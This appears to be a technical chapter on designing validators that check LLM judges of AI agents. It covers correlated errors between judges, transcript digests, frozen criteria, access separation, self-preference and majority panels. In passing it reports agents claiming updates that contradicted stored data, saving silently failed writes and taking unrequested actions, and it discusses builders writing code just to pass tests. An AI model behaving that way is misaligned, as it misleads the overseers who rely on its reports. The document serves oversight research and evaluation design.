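A validator that hasn't seen the evaluator's verdict can still repeat the evaluator's mistake if both work from the same material in the same way. Suppose both read the same summary of the customer-service transcript. The summary includes the cancellation but omits the fare class, which made the cancellation forbidden. Both judges will probably pass the agent, because nothing in the summary shows that it broke a rule.

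In the running example, suppose 30 of the evaluator's 40 misses come from facts the summary leaves out. A validator with the same summary misses those 30 as well. If it makes its other 10 misses independently, the two judges share about 31 misses, an error correlation of 0.7. A validator that reads the database might also miss 40 transcripts, but for unrelated reasons, and would share only about 8 of those misses with the evaluator.

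*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes a failure of this kind at a company that runs software for small service firms. One AI agent wrote the code for in-app payments from a written specification, and a second wrote tests from the same specification without seeing the code. The code soon passed the tests, but it got some final invoices wrong because it ignored deposits customers had paid outside the payment system and did not apply discounts correctly. The tests missed these errors because the specification did not cover those cases.

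The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts retrieving evidence or running a test before judging as a separate checking operation, but does not count producing several independent overall scores and then voting.

### Raw records or a digest

Many pipelines shorten a transcript before a judge reads it. Im's study shows how this can go wrong. In some episodes, a language model checked each database change the agent proposed, and in the strictest version it could block the change. The checker had the full policy but only a digest of the conversation. The digest kept the latest 20 messages and cut each to 800 characters. If the result still exceeded 6,000 characters, the digest kept only the latest eight messages.

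In one retail episode, the agent proposed a legitimate change to an order. The checker rejected it five times, mostly because the digest didn't show that the order was still pending. That information was in the database's reply, but at character 950. In another episode, the digest had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity, and the checker objected that the customer was not authenticated. About 59% of the database replies in the retail setting were longer than 800 characters. Im examined only a few episodes this closely, so the study doesn't show how often the digest was to blame. Overall, the checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im also found the same kind of cut in the software that prepared cases for the human annotators, and fixed it before they started.

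Raw records avoid this problem but can be long and expensive to read. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades AI assistants against lists of criteria. It keeps the records outside the prompt and lets the judge search them. An investigating model looks up specific values or short passages in the log and writes down what it finds. Before a finding can support a verdict, the system checks it against the original record. If a finding needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the finding and the passage it cites, and decides whether the passage supports the finding.

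SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96 on 860 criteria. Removing the separate model call lowered the score to 0.93. Putting the whole log in the prompt raised it by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

### The final state or the conversation

In one SAURON case, an assistant was supposed to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. The assistant replied that it had updated the report. The saved report listed the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account lookup in the log had returned $1,832.48. Neither figure looks wrong by itself, so a judge has to compare them to find the error.

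When Sanayei and colleagues gave SAURON only the final state, its F1 score fell by 0.15, the largest drop from any change they tried. But access to both sources was not enough for other judges. The researchers planted faults in assistants' runs and gave two competing judges the full log. For two types of fault, claims that contradicted the stored data and attempts to save something that silently failed, these judges flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. SAURON caught nearly all of these faults with few false alarms, but its developers ran the comparison and planted the faults themselves, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

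If the evaluator reads the conversation, the final state is usually the best new evidence for the validator, but a validator that compares only the databases will miss policy violations that leave the final state correct. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the agents' database changes were violations of this kind.

A validator can also use both sources by grading the same criteria twice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which does this for agents that operate a web browser. It scores each attempt once from the agent's record of its actions and again with screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that never appeared on the screen.

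### A fixed rule or a model

Im scored all 2,160 episodes in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with the answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the tool calls.
- The same judge read them with the company's policy in its prompt.
- A simple rule, with no model, failed an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for a change.

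The judge nearly always repeated its own verdict, so its frequent disagreement with the benchmark's scoring was not random variation. Almost all of the disagreement was in one direction. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

Human labels on 120 episodes show which checks were right. Im reran the judge on these episodes with complete transcripts, to rule out shortened transcripts as the cause of its misses, and added stronger models. The table gives the main results. "Wrong decisions" are the 53 episodes in which the annotators found that the agent had wrongly made, withheld or mishandled a change to the database.

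| Check | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule's perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes follows from how Im defined them. Im counted a change as forbidden if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the task had called for no change. The rule tests the second condition, so it could not have missed any of them. A fairer measure is that it caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time, so the rule would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation.

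It also relied on the benchmark's answer key for one fact per task, which was whether the correct list of actions included any change to the database. The benchmark's own scoring requires the complete correct final state. A live service has neither, but Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether the database should change. That would work for a question about baggage allowances, but not for cancellations, which the policy sometimes permits, unless someone also turned the policy's conditions into code.

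Even so, the rule would be a useful validator for GPT-4.1-mini. The two disagreed on 21.8% of episodes, or about 470, and the rule needs no model calls. Im did not test a pipeline that combined them.

Giving a judge more information did not reliably improve its judgments. The policy document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol much too strict. If a validator failed good transcripts at Sol's rate of 40 in 55, it would fail about 580 of the 800 in the running example, and most of those would go to the adjudicator. Im proposes splitting the policy into clauses and turning each into a separate check on the log, while keeping the clauses that need interpretation apart. Nobody has tested this on these episodes.

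### Criteria written before seeing the output

Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the scoring criteria and applied them in a single call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Their Universal Verifier therefore writes its criteria from the task alone, before reading the agent's attempt. They credit better criteria with roughly half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with human labels, but they call this estimate anecdotal, and it covers several changes besides writing the criteria first.

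They also tested whether a better model could replace a better method. They ran the judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, on the same model as their own Universal Verifier and compared the two on 106 attempts that outside annotators had labelled. The WebVoyager judge passed 28% of the failed attempts and the Universal Verifier passed 8%. But the Universal Verifier rejected more of the successful attempts, 31% compared with 18%.

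Criteria written in advance can't cover every way a task might go wrong. For example, an agent may buy the right product but add a warranty nobody asked for. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over the attempt to check for unrequested actions.

Sion and April make the same division in their design for checking software written by AI agents. In the first phase, the verifier receives the specification and the name of the class or function it will test, but not the code. It writes its tests, and the system freezes them. In the second phase, the verifier can read the code but not edit it, and it can add tests but not alter the frozen ones. It also receives slightly altered versions of the program that its tests failed to detect, so that it can write tests to detect them. When a test fails, the builder (the agent that wrote the code) learns which input failed and which requirement it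 violated, but never receives the test itself, so it can't write code just to satisfy the test.

The researchers ran their experiment with 46 planted faults five times on each of the three services. Sion and April wrote one service, and two AI models that were not under study wrote the others. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method of analysis before the main runs.

| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected |
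|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh context, specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Fresh context, both phases in order | 95.4% |
| Both phases, with a model from another provider | 85.1% |

The two-phase verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only the 12 faults where the results differed, and one of the three services showed no difference. The builder had usually handled a subtle requirement correctly but hadn't tested it. For example, one service used a key to prevent duplicate payments and had to tie that key to the user, not to the login session. The builder's code did this, but its tests never caught the planted fault that tied the key to the session.

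The verifier from another provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covered only one pair of models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5, so the result may reflect their abilities more than which providers they came from. The next section covers the wider evidence.

Starting from the specification also helped verifiers notice what it left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in their own service's specification. Verifiers that used the builder's model and started without the code raised two of these points in most runs. The builder and the verifier that received the code from the start never raised either. The points may have been harder to notice because the code had already settled them in one way.

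The tests also raised many false alarms. Every program that the builder delivered was correct, but a policy of blocking any program that failed a test would have blocked 14 of the 15. The main cause was the experimenters' harness, which ran every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the harness recorded each crash as a failed test. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that were initially counted as invalid. One builder noticed the problem and replied that the tests "were called without their arguments". With those tests run properly, the policy would still have blocked 8 of the 15 programs. Excluding every test that the reference version failed would have reduced that to 2. Because every delivered program was correct, the study can't show how many faulty ones the verifier would have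 stopped.

These verifiers checked software, so only some of the findings apply to validators, which check verdicts. The study compared a fresh verifier with the agent that had produced the work. An evaluator normally has a fresh context already, so the gain doesn't show that adding a validator with its own fresh context would improve on the evaluator alone. A validator's criteria are also usually written as sentences, so nobody can find the bad ones by running them against a correct program.

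The order of work does carry over. A validator can write its criteria from the task and the policy, freeze them, read the transcript, and then list any further criteria separately. A team can also try the criteria on transcripts it knows are good, which partly replaces the reference program. The pipeline should record a crashed check as an error, not a fail.

### Enforcing the separation

A validator may not comply with a prompt that tells it to ignore the evaluator's notes or leave its criteria alone. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-drafting system that does not rely on compliance. An agent called the Corroborator checks each draft against its sources, and another, the Critic, judges whether the draft would make sense to a reader who has not seen the sources. Every document has a visibility label, and each agent has only the functions that retrieve the kinds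 of document it may read. The Critic has no function for retrieving sources, so no instruction can make it consult them.

The Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Waites's observations cover 474 tasks with one model family and no comparison group, so they show that the arrangement is practical but not that it improves the results. The access rights hide the sources from the Critic but fail to hide the Corroborator's verdict. The Critic can retrieve feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports, and it normally receives a draft only after the Corroborator has approved it.

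Sengupta and colleagues separate their builder and tester by giving each its own job input and its own queue, with no shared conversation history. Sion and April recorded a hash of every frozen file in their registered protocol. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An evaluation team can use the same methods:

| Instruction in a prompt | What enforces it |
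|---|---|
| Ignore the evaluator's verdict | The validator's account has no permission to read the evaluator's records |
| Form your own view of the case | The validator runs as a separate job, with its own input and no shared history |
| Don't fit the criteria to the output | The software saves the criteria and their hash before it releases the output |
| Don't alter the evidence | The validator gets read-only access to a copy of the records |

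The first restriction matters most for a validator that can run commands, because it may come across the evaluator's files while looking for something else. These measures don't prevent someone from switching the validator off, which the section on control covers. They also can't correct a flaw in what both judges are meant to read, as the payments case showed.

### Letting the validator answer "cannot tell"

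If a validator can only pass or fail an output, it has to guess when the evidence doesn't settle the case. In the running example, the judges shared 30 misses because the summary left out facts they needed. If the validator answered "cannot tell" on those transcripts and the software sent them to the adjudicator, the judges would share about 1 miss instead of 31. The adjudicator would have more work, though. If the summary also leaves out such facts for 15% of the good transcripts, the same rate as for the bad ones, the adjudicator would receive up to 120 good transcripts as well.

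The validator should give a reason for this answer, because different reasons need different responses.

| Reason | Next step |
|---|---|
| A record is missing | Fetch the record and ask the validator again |
| The records conflict | Send the conflicting records to the adjudicator |
| The scoring guide allows both verdicts | Have its owner clarify the guide, then judge the case again |

Sengupta and colleagues put some failed tests in a category like the last one. If the specification allows several behaviours, they rewrite the specification, because asking the builder to try again would waste effort.

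A model may choose a side even when it is allowed to answer that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models factual claims with evidence and let them answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On the 150 claims that the dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence, the models answered "supported" or "refuted" 21 to 48% of the time, even though the prompt told them not to choose a side and included three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four answers, they chose a side 59 to 64% of the time. On the 35 claims with insufficient evidence, they chose a side 9 to 29% of the time with the first prompt.

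The models could often recognise the conflict. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence contained material support for the claim and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra found both, with quotations, on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. Making the models list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of choosing a side fell from 29% to 18%, but it also wrongly reported conflict on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%.

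The labels behind these rates are uncertain. When two people relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10. The evidence for the effect of the prompt's wording is stronger, because the same models were tested on the same claims. Other research has similar findings. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions with missing information, models decided too early more often than they abstained needlessly, and reducing one error increased the other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the text they were given was insufficient.

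A validator's prompt should therefore state when "cannot tell" is the right answer. The team can test whether the validator gives that answer by removing the decisive record from some transcripts and leaving others intact. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes a similar test but doesn't treat every firm verdict as an error, since a model may know a public fact from memory. A model is less likely to know the contents of a company's private database.

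The software around a judge can also create or remove these answers. SAURON marks any criterion that is still undecided when its budget runs out as unmet. Im called the judge twice on each episode and counted a split as a pass. Both defaults turn an unsettled case into an ordinary verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 verdicts of "not enough information" and found the reverse in 18 of them, where the judge had reached a verdict and a rule in the software had overridden it. The judge itself had left the other 15 undecided. Across ten judges, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. A pipeline should store the validator's own answer separately from anything the software puts in its place, so the team can tell whether to fix the evidence, the prompt or the rule.

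## Choosing a model for the validator

A team that hides the evaluator's verdict from the validator and gives the validator its own evidence must still choose the validator's model. It can run the evaluator's model again in a fresh context, use another model from the same developer, or use one from a different developer. On average, a different developer's model, probably trained on partly different data, makes errors that overlap less with the evaluator's. But the average difference is small, overlap varies far more between individual pairs of models, and the benefit can disappear if the validator is slightly less accurate.

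### How alike the models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's HELM (71 models). For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

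Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair predict this agreement. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on the Hugging Face data and 13 on HELM, even if they had different developers. Models from different developers can also be very similar. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

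These percentages describe only the questions that both models got wrong, not how often that happens, so they are not error correlations as defined earlier. They matter most for a judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the subject system's, because it will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them: both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The measure, called CAPA, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

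κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

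Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, replacing both the evaluator and the validator with better models will reduce their errors, but the two will have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

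Both studies used exam questions to test models that are now old. More recent tests of models as judges give different results on how much their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But only two pairs shared a developer, and on a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the gap between the two kinds of pair was more than twice as large.

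Even a validator built on a different type of model may repeat the evaluator's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster errs in the same direction when something unforeseeable happens.

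The best evidence that judges from different developers make different errors comes from judges of AI agents. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave judges 2,458 cases, each a research report or a coding agent's transcript with one criterion to check. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the transcripts. If overlap means the errors two models shared as a fraction of all the errors either made, the error correlation was roughly 0.2. On the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and tended to treat optional steps as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked a missing step.

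The choice of cases may explain part of the gap between 0.2 and Kohli's 0.39. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, while Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On such items, several models may all be marked wrong for the same defensible reading of a sentence. A company's policy probably contains both clear and ambiguous clauses, so neither figure can replace a measurement on the company's own transcripts.

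### How much a different family helps

A lower error correlation is useful only if it reduces the number of bad outputs that get past both judges. Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for shared misses appeared in the first section, measured both the correlation and the shared misses. They used 15 open-weight models from five families (developers' lines of related models), ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether fixed claims were true or false, using five datasets that covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical entailment and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

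Their main comparison of model families uses probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the activations. Shared misses are false claims that both models' probes classify as true.

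| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types of probe, but it cut shared misses by less than a percentage point with mass-mean probes and slightly raised them with logistic ones. This is partly because two families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the rate of shared misses with mass-mean probes was still 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs, and with logistic probes it was 8.4% for both.

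The formula explains why the gain is so small. With mass-mean probes and those two models removed, about half of the shared misses came from chance overlap, which was nearly the same within families (4.9%) as across them (5.1%). The part due to correlation fell from 4.9% within families to 3.8% across them. The difference in shared misses was no longer detectable among models of similar size.

Shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a pair's family barely predicts how it will perform. Changing the family might affect written verdicts differently, though their errors were about as correlated as those of the mass-mean probes (0.25 and 0.28).

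In the running example, if the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, the two judges' shared misses would drop from about 20 to 16. That reduction would disappear if the new validator missed 26% of bad transcripts instead of 20%.

### A fresh context or a second model

Running the evaluator's model again is the cheapest option, but it exposes only random errors. Peng and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from one model improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five verdicts.

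*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a fresh run of the same model with other developers' models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song tested ten review conditions with 90 sessions each. In two, Claude reviewed the work once or twice in the session that had produced it. In the other eight, the reviewer worked in a new session and received the work either alone or with the original request.

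| Reviewer in a new session | F1 score, work only (out of 100) | F1 score, work and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |

The scores are low partly because reviewers got no credit for finding real errors that nobody had planted. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh Claude session was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original session (27.1).

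That last score also weakens the case for a fresh context. Song had earlier reported that Claude reviewed its work significantly better in a new session. While auditing the records for this paper, Song found that in one original-session run, 92% of the reviewer's findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. Nobody could confirm that the model had written them. Leaving out that run reduced the fresh session's advantage from 4.1 points to 1.5, which is not significant. In Sion and April's experiment, by contrast, a fresh context helped, but switching to another provider's model did not.

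Song's results for pairs of reviews are more relevant to a team with an evaluator and a validator. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, significantly more than the 64 found by two fresh Claude reviews. But this may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could be due to chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54. They both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

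The comparison of 85 with 64 also used the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Other combinations of runs gave lower totals for both kinds of pair. When Song applied the same comparison to published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

Which model reviews better may depend on the material. When both saw only the work, Claude scored higher on code (40.7 to 29.8) and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials (40.7 to 24.5). Song did not test these differences for significance. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it matched keywords in each review against Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

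Song tentatively concludes that a second model helps if it reviews at least as well as the first, but the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the models being different.

### Judges that favour related models

The validator's relation to the subject system matters, as well as its relation to the evaluator. Many studies have found that LLM judges tend to rate their own outputs too highly, a bias called self-preference, and some have found a similar preference for outputs from models in the same family. A validator with this bias would miss more failures when the subject system came from its own family. If the evaluator also came from that family, the two would tend to miss the same failures.

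A validator may overrate a model partly because the two make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, wrong answers that matched its own were marked correct. This inflated the scores of most models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same developer. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

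Self-preference is easy to overstate, because a judge's own answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier measurements and compares a judge's scores with more trustworthy judgments of the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families chose between pairs of answers from those families, and no judge saw its own output.

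Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing the support that the family's answers received from their own judge and from the other three. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points, while Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and the others, showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. Answers from a judge's own family were also much easier for it to predict word by word, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the estimated effect. The order of the answers mattered more than their origin, and swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases.

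Not every model family shows the bias in every test. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them.

A judge can also be lenient towards an agent for reasons unrelated to a shared model family. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in the running example. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a Claude agent's failed conversations 22.8 percentage points more often than a GPT-4o agent's failures on the same tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini also favoured the Claude agent, by 16.6 and 19.3 points.

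GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, rated the GPT-4o agent well above the Claude agent. The benchmark's policy forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and the two agents handled this rule differently. GPT-6 Sol enforced it, but the benchmark's own scoring did not, which probably explains the gap. A team that saw only GPT-6 Sol's verdicts might have attributed the gap to a bias towards OpenAI's models.

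### Weighing accuracy against difference

Suppose the team in the running example is comparing several validators for its evaluator, which misses 40 of the 200 bad transcripts. The shared-miss formula gives these results:

| Validator | Validator's miss rate | Error correlation with evaluator | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and equally accurate | 20% | 0.5 | 12.0% (24 of 200) |
| More different but weaker | 35% | 0.3 | 12.7% (25 of 200) |
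| More different and equally accurate | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% (18 of 200) |
| Similar but more accurate | 10% | 0.5 | 8.0% (16 of 200) |

For the weaker validator, the overlap due to chance is 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the overlap due to correlation is 0.3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.057. The total is 12.7%, slightly worse than the similar validator's 12.0%. To do better than the similar validator, the weaker validator would need an error correlation below 0.26 or a miss rate below 32%.

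The last row shows that a stronger model from the evaluator's own developer can be a good choice. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 28 more wrong decisions than GPT-4.1-mini, also from OpenAI, so it must have caught at least 28 that GPT-4.1-mini missed, however correlated their errors were. It also raised more false alarms.

A team can't choose a validator by shared misses alone, because a validator that failed every transcript would have none. The team also needs a limit on false alarms, based on how many cases its adjudicator has time to settle. It then chooses the validator with the fewest measured shared misses from those within that limit.

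Applying the rule doesn't require calculating an error correlation. The team needs reference labels for a sample of the subject system's transcripts and the evaluator's verdicts on them. It then runs each candidate blind on the bad transcripts that the evaluator passed and on a sample of good ones. Since every candidate faces the same evaluator, the one that catches the most of the evaluator's misses has the fewest shared misses. The candidates should include a second run of the evaluator's own model. If a model from another developer catches no more than that, it adds nothing for its extra cost. (Gorbett and colleagues also derive a minimum for shared errors that needs no labels, which the section on measurement explains.)

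With only 40 evaluator misses, a lead of one or two could easily be luck. If candidates are that close, the team can choose the one with fewer false alarms, or one unrelated to the subject system. The team should also check the winner on new transcripts, because the best of several candidates on one sample usually does a little worse on the next. It should repeat the test whenever the evaluator, the validator or the subject system changes. The judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* had different error rates for two agents doing the same tasks, so a validator that worked well for one agent may not suit its replacement.

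## Using several validators and combining their verdicts

If one validator catches some of the evaluator's mistakes, several might catch more. The usual argument for a panel is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose M people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If they err independently, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When M is odd, the majority is right with probability

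P = Σ C(M, k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than M/2

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose those k voters from all M.

Each judge in the running example misses 20% of the 200 bad transcripts and wrongly fails 5% of the 800 good ones. Suppose the team takes the majority verdict of three such judges with independent errors. A bad transcript gets through if at least two of them miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Misses fall from 40 to about 21, and false alarms from 40 to about 6. With nine judges, about 4 misses and almost no false alarms would remain.

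These gains depend on the validators making independent errors. Correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at city council meetings in three ways, each with different input, and was right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point above the best of the three.

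An accurate panel of independent validators should also disagree fairly often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent from it in about 61% of cases. In the running example, nine independent judges would be unanimous on only about 530 of the 1,000 transcripts. If nine judges with the same error rates were unanimous on 900, their errors would have to be correlated.

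### What a correlated panel is worth

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel does. Kohli's formula for this number comes from survey sampling and follows from the variance of an average.

Let each judge's error be 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that every judge's error has variance σ² and that the mean correlation between pairs is φ. The average error of k judges then has variance

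(1/k²) · [k·σ² + k(k−1)·φ·σ²] = σ² · (1 + (k−1)·φ) / k

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges' own variances and the second from the covariances between them. For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k−1)·φ)

Kohli's nine judges had a mean error correlation of 0.391, so their effective number, meaning the number of independent judges they are equivalent to, is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

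| Judges | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.391 between judges, going from five judges to nine adds the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent judge. Keeping five judges and lowering the correlation to 0.2 adds far more.

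### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, and on 1,000 items from each of three datasets about how sentences relate to each other. To estimate how independent judges would have performed, Kohli grouped the items in the three sentence datasets by how much people disagreed about them. Within each group, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, then simulated 10,000 rounds of votes in which the judges had the same error rates but erred independently.

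| Dataset | Predicted accuracy if independent | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
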